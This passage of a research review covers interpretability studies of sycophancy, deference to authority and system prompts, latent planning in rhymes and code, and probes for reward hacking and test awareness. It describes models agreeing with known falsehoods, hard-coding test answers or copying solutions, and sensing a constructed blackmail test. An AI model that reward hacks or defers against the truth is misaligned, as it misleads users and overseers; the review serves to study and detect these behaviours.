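Agreeing with a claim that a model can recognise as false resembles lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared directions for sycophancy and lying in six models and found cosine similarities ranging from 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Pandey reads the sycophancy and lying directions before the model answers, so neither requires the model to defer or lie. For the sycophancy direction, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", and Pandey contrasts wrong answers with right ones. For the lying direction, the model has to judge whether a statement is true, and Pandey contrasts false statements with true ones. Because both directions contrast false claims with true ones, we should expect some overlap. The 95th percentile of cosines for directions from shuffled labels was 0.30 to 0.50, which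 leaves Llama only 0.06 above this chance level.

This also helps explain why Pandey's probes transferred better than the truth probes of Ying and colleagues, which scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Pandey's probes, trained on users' wrong answers, detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. Both tasks required the probes to detect an error, but not whether the model was giving in to it.

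Pandey found 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B that ranked among the 15 most important for both contrasts. Silencing them raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. The heads apparently help Gemma disagree with the user but aren't needed to judge facts. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, so their role differs between models. In every model tested, the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors.

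Two directions can overlap this much and still be separable. Suppose sycophancy adds $u = (1, 0)$ to an activation and lying adds $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.6, and a lie detector that uses $v$ gives a score of 0.6 to sycophancy without a lie. Subtracting the shared part fixes this:

$$w = v - (u \cdot v)\,u = (0,\ 0.8)$$

Sycophancy alone now scores 0, and lying scores 0.64 with or without sycophancy. However, the signal is weaker, because only a share $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$ of the length of $v$ remains. That share is 90% at a cosine of 0.44 and 68% at 0.73, which is often enough. At 0.99, the cosine between the two kinds of agreement in Qwen's early layers, it is 14%, and noise could easily hide the signal. Finding $w$ also requires examples of each concept without the other, which Pandey's contrasts don't provide.

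### Experts and evidence

Deference depends on who is speaking, so a direct test is to keep the claim the same and change the speaker. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added the same wrong hint to medical exam questions and attributed it to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. On questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect shrank with each step down in rank, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

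The researchers also trained probes to read the correct option letter from activations on prompts without a hint. On the questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the accuracy of these probes fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers. Chance is 25%, so the probes were now reading the hinted letter. Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer, but a probe for the option letter may just read the answer that the model is about to give. In one of their examples, Gemma evidently still had the knowledge, because it correctly worked out a patient's expected test results despite the hint, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

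Next, for each question, they subtracted the activation under the student's hint from the one under the physician's hint. Adding each question's own difference back made a lower-ranked hint nearly as damaging as the physician's. Adding the average difference over all questions did almost nothing, so they conclude that no general "trust more" direction exists. That goes too far, because they tested only one late layer in each model, where the difference may mostly encode the hinted letter. The letter changes from question to question, so it largely cancels in the average. A direction for the speaker's authority could still exist in earlier layers.

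A physician's opinion is also evidence, and a model that ignored it entirely would be less useful. Shapira and colleagues tested how closely deference is linked to updating on evidence inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model they selected 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should reduce deference to the user without disturbing ordinary answers. Setting these weights to zero made the models less deferential, but also less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources, even though the selection had used no examples of such information.

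When the researchers repeated the selection with only reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new samples. The two behaviours therefore share some but not all of their weights. The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work, which fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise is separate. The selected weights generalised to new wordings more reliably than probes and steering directions for sycophancy did.

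The same link showed up in behaviour. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a more credible source less often (27% against 98%). A low sycophancy score can therefore partly reflect a general resistance to suggestions, including those from credible sources.

### Conflicting instructions

Models also defer to instructions. A developer's system prompt is supposed to outrank the user's messages, but many models don't treat it that way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. The researchers put one instruction from each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

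A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. This result doesn't show that the model represents whom it ought to obey. The model is about to start its reply at that point, so its activations must contain some information about which instruction it will follow.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues accept this and compare the probe with a classifier given only the pair of instructions, their phrasing and which one is in the system prompt. It reached 0.80. Even this baseline is probably too weak. Suppose Llama tends to write prose rather than JSON, regardless of which prompt asks for it. It then follows the system prompt when that prompt asks for prose, but not when it asks for JSON. The baseline adds one weight for the pair and one for the arrangement, so it can't represent this reversal when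 the instructions swap places. A classifier with a separate weight for each combination could, and it might close much of the gap with the probe without any information about authority.

Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect. The researchers trained probes on four of the conflicts separately and averaged their directions. Adding the average at layer 12 raised obedience to the system prompt on those conflicts from 13% to 53%, counting only coherent replies. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 16%. The averaged direction did almost nothing in two of the eight arrangements, including the one where the system prompt asked for JSON or its counterpart in a fixed order, so it doesn't make the model obey the developer in general.

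*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared conflicts between system and user with three social conflicts: a chief executive against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority against a minority. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted the outcome in each case with an AUROC above 0.89. The directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another but differed from the one for system and user. The model may treat formal rank and social standing differently, but the difference may also reflect the format of the prompt, because all the social conflicts were written inside the user's message. Steering from system conflicts towards social ones didn't restore obedience to the system prompt.

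### What nobody has crossed

Across these studies, the outcome of deference is the easiest part to read from activations. Probes can detect whether a model has given in, or which instruction it is about to follow, with scores above 0.9 on data like their training data. The evidence for a specific representation is strongest for praise, which researchers have varied independently of agreement and steered separately. Agreement with false claims can be separated from agreement with true ones, but a probe could do this by combining signals for agreement and for truth.

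Deference means giving way because of who is speaking, and researchers have not isolated this dependence on the speaker in activations. Joswin and colleagues varied the speaker's rank, but the claim was always wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise and whether the claim was true, but always used the same speaker. Shapira and colleagues varied both the speaker and whether the claim was true, but they studied behaviour and weights and did not train a probe for deference.

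For the question about the hottest planet, a fuller set of examples would vary five things: whether the claim comes from the user, a stranger or an astronomer, whether it is true, whether the temperature table is included, whether the reply gives in or holds firm, and whether the reply is polite or blunt. That makes 48 combinations. The most informative comparison is between the user and the stranger when both make the same unsupported claim and the model gives the same reply. If a probe could still distinguish cases where the speaker changed the answer from cases where the model would have given it anyway, it would have found something closer to deference than any current probe has.

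## Planning

Like deference, which depends on who is speaking, planning is rarely evident from the wording of a reply, because it depends on words the model hasn't written yet. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" may already have selected "accountant", or it may have written "an" by chance and then selected a word to follow it.

### Four things called planning

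Papers use the word for at least four different things. The examples here are mostly invented.

| What people call planning | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Text about plans | "The council plans to widen the bridge." | Read the words |
| A written step that lays out a plan | "First I'll split the heptagon into triangles, then add up their areas." | Read the text in context |
| Information about later output in earlier activations | After a line that ends in "fright", a probe predicts that the next line will end in "night". | Test a probe on new examples |
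| A represented goal that causes earlier choices | A model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". | Change the goal and see whether the earlier word changes |

In the strict sense, a model plans only when it chooses steps to reach a goal. A sentence about a council's plans is not evidence of the model's own goals. A plan the model writes may guide the text that follows, but the model can write that plan one word at a time without deciding its contents in advance.

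Information about later output is easy to mistake for a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output far in advance, but the model isn't planning, because no number depends on a later one.

They therefore set two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the activations represent a later word or concept and this representation causes the model to produce it. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the words that prepare for it. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the second condition probably fails.

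A probe can't establish either condition, because the model may not use what the probe reads, as with the phrase boundaries in BERT.

### Written plans

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies the steps that models write when they solve mathematics problems. It uses correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. GPT-5 divided each solution into passages and labelled each one by its function, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. Of the eight main labels, only decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones) belongs to the planning stage.

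Probes easily detected decomposition from the average activation of a passage, with AUROCs of 0.98 in Qwen3-8B, 0.99 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 in Gemma4-31B. Across all eight labels, the probes averaged 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the better of two text-only classifiers based on word counts.

Decomposition was the main exception to this advantage. The text-only classifier slightly beat the probe on a second measure, AUPRC. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages the share of flagged passages that really are decomposition as the threshold falls and the classifier finds more of them. Jeong and colleagues attribute the result to stock phrases. A phrase like "let's break this into cases" identifies some passages almost perfectly, and a classifier scores higher on AUPRC when its most confident predictions are right.

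Written planning is thus largely lexical, but the probe seems to detect function as well as wording. Jeong and colleagues compared each decomposition passage they tested with two others, one with similar words but a different function and one with different words but the same function. In every case, the decomposition passage's probe score was closer to that of the passage with the same function. The probe also kept an AUROC of 0.90 in Qwen3-8B on passages containing words typical of other functions.

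Even so, these probes show only that the model represents what kind of step the text expresses. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could match them without seeing the activations. (The labels are somewhat noisy: in a check on 84 passages, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 76% of the time.) A probe that detected decomposition before the model started writing it would be more interesting.

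Jeong and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it and measured how much the token's score for the passage's function fell. In a version with fewer examples, the fall was statistically significant for five of the eight functions, but not for decomposition. This could be because the opening words of a decomposition passage are enough to identify its function, or because the sample was too small.

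### Predicting a response from its prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters respond to prompts. They trained probes to predict six properties of the responses from the models' activations on the prompts, before the models had written anything. Each probe was a small nonlinear neural network with one hidden layer, and the researchers searched for the best model layer and probe size.

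The probes predicted every property better than chance, including on a second dataset of the same kind. For example, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems could partly predict the number of reasoning steps on another. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

Their baseline for the four classification tasks was random guessing, which ignores how much the prompt itself gives away:

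| Property of the response | Example prompt from the study | What a reader could infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Why oceans matter to the global ecosystem | The question calls for an essay, not a word |
| Number of reasoning steps | Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour | The problem takes one or two operations |
| Animal in a story | A story that opens with a big car named Dependable | Some animals fit the setting better than others |
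| Multiple-choice answer | Where Sammy would go to find people | "Populated areas" is the obvious option |
| Whether the answer is correct | A medical exam question about nerve damage | How hard the question is |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | A claim from a fact-checking dataset | How well known the fact is |

For most of these, a person who had never seen the model could also do better than chance. Testing on a second dataset doesn't address this, because hard questions are hard in both datasets. A text-only baseline trained on the prompts would have shown how much the activations add to what can be predicted from the text.

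There is also a more basic problem. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt $x$ completely determines the response $y$. For any property $g$ of the response,

$$y = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(y) = g(f(x))$$

where $f$ stands for the whole process of generation. Everything about the response is therefore already implicit in the prompt, whether or not the model plans. The probes show that a small network can work out some properties from the activations, which is informative about how the model represents prompts. It doesn't require the model to have chosen anything yet.

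If the model samples its words instead, one response to a prompt might feature a parrot and another a squirrel, even though both start from identical activations. A probe on the prompt could then predict at most how likely each animal is, not which one appears in a given response.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then word-by-word writing, then a final phase in which the text so far makes the outcome clearer. But they trained these probes on the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model stores the information differently while writing. The model may also not need to carry the information forward, since attention can retrieve it from the prompt.

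In another comparison, the probes predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the lengths of many earlier responses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether any of this information influences what the model writes.

### A goal that changes an earlier word

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning using the choice between "a" and "an". The correct article depends on the next word, so a model that gets it right on a new description has probably anticipated that word. They gave descriptions of professions and objects to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and examined the internals of the five smallest.

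All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but "a" is also the more common article. The two smallest models always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models between these in size had intermediate rates.

To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but use a few interpretable features to reproduce a feed-forward network's output. In Qwen3-14B, a feature for accounting was active at the word "is", before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help.

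Two explanations of this don't involve planning. The first is that "accountant" and "an" often occur together, so the feature might promote both words directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the accounting feature could affect the output only directly. Its effect became much weaker, so it acts mostly through other features, including some that promote "an".

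The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for a second task, in which the number of dogs falls from 5 to 1 and the model has to write "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". The larger models also planned in this task. Some smaller ones could calculate the number correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so being able to work out a later word is not enough for planning.

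This is planning in the strict sense, but only one word ahead. Rhyming poetry tests planning over a longer span, because setting up a good rhyme often takes a whole line.

### Claude's rabbit

The best-known evidence for planning further ahead comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

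Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too, since "like a starving habit" would make little sense. Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with the first line.

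This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, at least in the examples. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that across 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time, and that the Anthropic researchers found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. So Claude may not plan every rhyme, although the tool can also miss features that exist. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

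### The line break in open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A typical prompt is a line about feeling a sudden sense of "fright", which the model might complete with a line ending in "night". They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the line break or other tokens.

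On average, the target word came eight tokens after the line break. As a control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on ordinary text. Their accuracy fell with each extra token of distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than that of a baseline that used only token frequency. The probes on couplets did far better at the same distance. In the largest model of each family, the final word was also much easier to predict at the line break than at the first token of the new line.

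The control shows that models don't routinely carry readable information about the token eight places ahead, but it doesn't show that the couplet probes detected a prediction of the rhyme word. Ordinary text rarely contains a word that determines the sound of another word eight tokens later. In the couplet, "fright" does this, and it is right next to the line break, so attention could have copied its sound there. A closer control would put the same line in a prose passage, where nothing has to rhyme.

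Ma and Rui accept that a probe can't distinguish a plan from a passive copy, so they also used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, for example "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the activations at one token of the first run with those from the second, and counted how often the completed line rhymed with "fear". In one case, the model went on to hope that "someone would appear". These are the results when they replaced all layers at once, for six of the models:

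| Model | Final word clearly more readable at the line break than one token later | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word (%) | New rhyme after patching the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | No | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | Yes | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85 | 67 |

The rhyme can therefore be read from activations at the line break in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B uses the copy stored there. The other models take the rhyme from the earlier rhyme word, so changing the copy has almost no effect on them.

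Replacing activations one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In early layers, only replacements at the rhyme word had much effect. Around layer 30 this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of replacements at the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what they carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain (the 95% interval for the peak is 48–78%), but the difference between the models is too large for the small sample to explain.

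Ma and Rui tested where the model stores the information. A model could plan just as well by attending to the rhyme word throughout the line, so their results don't show that Gemma-3-27B plans and the other models don't. The handover also doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B plans in the strict sense, because they counted rhymes and didn't measure whether the earlier words in the line changed to prepare for the new rhyme. Gemma might store the required sound at the line break and not use it until the last word.

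### Applying formal criteria to the couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wrote criteria that do cover the earlier words. They start from sparse autoencoder features. Let $d_f$ be the direction that feature $f$ adds to an activation $h$, with $W_U$ giving the token scores as before:

$$\text{scores}(f) = W_U\, d_f, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\, d_f$$

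A feature encodes a future word if that word has one of the highest scores on the left. To test whether the feature matters, the researchers suppress it at an early token, as on the right, and let the model rewrite the rest. The model was planning only if suppressing the feature changes the current word and at least one word between it and the future word, and removes the future word from the text.

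Here is how the criteria apply to Claude's couplet:

1. The future word is "rabbit", and the features for it are active at the line break.
2. Suppressing them leaves "His hunger was" as it is, so these words give no evidence of planning.
3. The next word changes from "like" to "a", so we can take "like" as the current word.
4. Between "like" and "rabbit", the words "a starving" give way to "powerful".
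5. "Rabbit" disappears, and the line ends in "habit".

If the features directly promote the word "rabbit", Claude was planning when it wrote "like". The criteria don't show that it was planning when it wrote "His", even though the features were already active. The criteria therefore apply to a particular word choice, not to the poem as a whole.

Gemma-2-2B completed the same first line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues searched word by word and found no features that both promoted "habit" and influenced the words before it. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so the model seems to have written "a crunchy" without planning the noun that would follow, which the researchers call improvisation. The features behind the final choice included some for speech sounds and some for compulsion, as in "had to grab", and "habit" fits both.

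We might expect a model that chooses its rhyme last to write an odd phrase like "a crunchy habit." But this result comes from a single couplet, and the criteria could miss some plans because they require a feature for a specific future word. A model might decide only on a sound and choose its words to keep several rhymes available. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models represent rhymes in roughly this way, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.

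Jacopin's experiments on Gemma-2-2B fit the improvisation account. In one, the model had to finish a four-line poem whose last line began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" was 0.457 when the intervention was at the last token of the prompt, and about 0.00000005 everywhere else. By the last token, only the rhyme was left to write, so the model could no longer choose earlier words to lead up to it. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning result, but according to a July 2026 correction, the same intervention at the line break has no effect in this model or in Llama-3.2-1B.

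The same small model does sometimes plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. As the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature already promoted the "1" that would come several tokens later. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The comma is only useful if something follows it, so this is a small but clear case of the model choosing one token to prepare for a later one.

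The method gave a definite answer for only 24 of the 60 tasks, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The difficult cases included those where the future word was already in the prompt and those where suppression produced nonsense. Nonsense meets the criteria too easily, because any intervention that wrecks the text will change the current word and remove the future one.

Before instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some failures it still planned, but towards the wrong word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning rather than creating it, though the planning tasks may also have been harder.

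### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Changing the earlier words isn't quite the same as making them suit the new ending, and two studies of this reached opposite conclusions. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue that planning is universal in the 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in couplets by Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The first study also included Qwen3 models.

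To change a rhyme, for example from "-ick" to "-ain", Maar and colleagues added a steering vector at a single token. The vector was the difference in mean activations between lines with the two endings. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B continued a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, although less well in a few that rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect mainly in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B.

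To test whether models prepare for a rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from a completed second line and had the model finish it without seeing the first line. If the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead to an "-ick" word, it should supply one unusually often. In all 23 models, completions matched the line's original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme, completions matched the new rhyme about as often as completions of ordinary lines matched theirs.

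Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme by steering, but they used transcoder features. With steering, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without it, they produced the original rhyme around 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But when the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the changed words than after the original ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but not backward.

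Differences between the tests could explain much of this. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so only the second line can suggest a rhyme, and even a weak hint in its wording should show up. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, which pushes the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever the other words are. A small contribution from the wording would therefore be easy to miss.

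However, the more sensitive test could also detect something other than planning. Words that end in "-ain" include "rain" and "pain", so a difference in means for this ending may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. Steering with it could make the model write about the weather, which would make "rain" more likely even if the model had not planned that ending. Unsteered lines have a similar problem, because a first line about night makes related words such as "light" more likely in the second. A control with lines on the same themes but different rhymes would help separate planning from the effect of theme.

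Failed interventions are also weak evidence against planning. Jacopin tried six common methods of changing Gemma-2-2B's rhymes, including steering with differences between activations, and all failed. Maar and colleagues succeeded with much the same kind of steering across their models, so the outcome depends a lot on where and how researchers intervene.

Planning seems to increase with scale. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger Qwen3 models that prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night", but none that prepare for whole lines. They suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect its next prediction. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this correction, since the model has to continue from whatever it wrote.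 All the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

### Is there a direction for planning?

Even where the evidence for planning is good, researchers have isolated the concept being planned rather than the planning itself. Hanna and Ameisen's feature for accounting seems to represent the concept wherever it occurs, not only when the model is about to write "accountant". A probe that reads this feature therefore can't distinguish a model that is planning to write the word from one that has just read it. The two cases differ in how later layers use the representation.

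Those later steps also vary by task. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the effect of a planned rhyme, but the heads that transfer rhymes contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. If so, there is little reason to expect a probe trained on planned rhymes to work on code or on a hidden goal.

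None of these studies trained a probe to distinguish planned words from improvised ones. To do that, researchers would need pairs of model runs with the same text, where only one run had the goal in advance, and would have to use interventions to identify which one. Nainani and colleagues' method could provide such labels, but its 13 planning cases and 11 improvised ones are far too few to train on, and they come from different programs.

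## Reward hacking and awareness of being tested

Researchers can't check for reward hacking or test awareness as directly as they can check for rhyme planning, where they can change the planned rhyme and see whether the words leading up to it change. Reward hacking and test awareness both depend on how the model represents what it is doing, which the text may not show.

Reward hacking means satisfying the score without doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) works with two quantities, a proxy reward $R$, which is the score the model can earn, and a gold reward $R^{\star}$, which reflects what the developers actually want. A hack has a high $R$ and a low $R^{\star}$, but so does a lucky mistake. In these invented examples, a user asks for a function that sorts lists, and three lists serve as tests:

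| What the model does | Passes the tests | Sorts correctly in general | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working function | Yes | Yes | Honest solution |
| Stores the three expected answers and returns them | Yes | No | Reward hacking |
| Writes a function that loses duplicates, which the tests don't contain | Yes | No | Honest mistake |
| Writes an article about programmers who cheat on tests | No tests | No function | Writing about cheating |

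This hack can be detected from the code, but not every hack can. If a model is told to work out a solution but recalls a published one instead, its code may be identical to an honest solution.

Test awareness means that the model represents its situation as an evaluation, which is different from recognising a familiar test format. An old exam question pasted in by a student who wants help looks like a benchmark but isn't a test of the model. A safety test may look like an ordinary request to tidy up some files.

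### Probes for reward hacking

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It reported reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) on three common agent benchmarks. Typical behaviour included recognising the task as an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions not to.

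Copying the solution is reward hacking because it earns the score without doing the task, whereas recognising an evaluation doesn't do this by itself. The reported rates of hacking therefore depend on how broad the definition is. If the labels count mere recognition as hacking, a probe could score well partly by detecting test awareness.

Goodfire computed its direction as a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast in speed tests but not in normal use. Another was about an image-conversion system that cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later.

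If a direction built from code also responds to prose about computer makers cheating, it probably doesn't depend on a few programming keywords. But in both cases the model is only reading about cheating, not doing it. The same direction might raise false alarms when a model summarises an article on exam fraud, or warns a user that their tests have a loophole. Texts like these would make good hard negatives.

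According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also found that difference-in-means probes detect reward hacking easily. Its researchers extracted directions from agentic coding tasks and steered with them only when an activation passed a threshold. This reduced hacking on natural-language tasks too, so the directions' effect is evidently not limited to code.

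Comparing two models gives weaker evidence. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of reward-hacking examples and ordinary instructions. The researchers trained their monitor only on activations from models fine-tuned on 0% and 100% hacking examples, then applied it to models fine-tuned on 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The monitor generalised to these mixtures, and the signal often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted.

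An early, persistent signal would be useful for stopping a hack in progress. However, a monitor could also produce this signal by detecting the model's fine-tuning rather than an individual hack. Comparing honest and hacking responses from the same fine-tuned model would help rule this out.

Response length is another confound. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that logistic regression on the last token or on the average activation was highly sensitive to length. The researchers switched to attention pooling so that a long honest passage before or after the hack would affect the score less.

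Such probes add little to a monitor that reads the transcript if a program can check for the hack, as the title of *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* suggests. For example, a program can easily check whether a model has edited a test file.

Where no such check exists, a language model isn't always the strongest text-only baseline. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitors on nine tasks, and on six of them, either a probe or a classifier based on weighted word counts beat the language models. The probe and the classifier both had training examples from each task, which is a considerable advantage. A probe may therefore beat a transcript reader because of its training examples rather than its access to activations, and a word-count baseline would help tell which. The comparison should also use the same false-alarm rate for every monitor, since any monitor catches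 more hacks when its threshold is lower.

### Probes for test awareness

Most test-awareness probes use the difference in mean activations between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues computed a direction at each of a model's 80 layers for each of six training datasets. They used a separate set of labelled prompts to choose the best direction for each dataset, then validated the six they had chosen. They compared the probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions that had the same statistics as the probes.

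These baselines rule out the crudest shortcuts, but a probe could still be detecting the layout of a multiple-choice question. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It used the same synthetic contrast set on models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that probe performance improves with model size along a power law. Larger models may be more aware of being tested, or they may just represent typical test wording more clearly.

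As the section on matched contrast sets described, Devbunova found that a probe trained on the usual data mistakes benchmark format for a test. In another control, Devbunova rewrote user messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of them as tests. The probe was therefore responding to rigid templates rather than formality.

Devbunova also tested the probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models' safety. It classified every prompt as ordinary use. This is wrong if the probe is supposed to detect whether a prompt comes from a test, but it may be right if the probe is supposed to detect whether the model represents the prompt as a test, since a bare harmful request could easily come from a real user. By contrast, Nguyen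 and colleagues' probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The studies used different models and training data, but their probes disagree so completely that they probably don't measure the same thing, even though they share a name.

Another option is to match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task under a test framing and an ordinary one, matched for style, length and topic, and tested the probe on four separate datasets. The researchers seem too confident that the probe is unlikely to capture anything unrelated, because the test framings could mention a benchmark or test explicitly. The direction may therefore represent having been told about a test, and a model that works out for itself that a scenario is artificial may not have the same activations.

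### Unspoken awareness in Claude

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in words, so researchers don't have to choose a contrast in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one run of a blackmail test like the one in the emotion study, Claude decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but the description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

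To measure how often this happens, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, so the grading was reliable, but the descriptions themselves could still be wrong.

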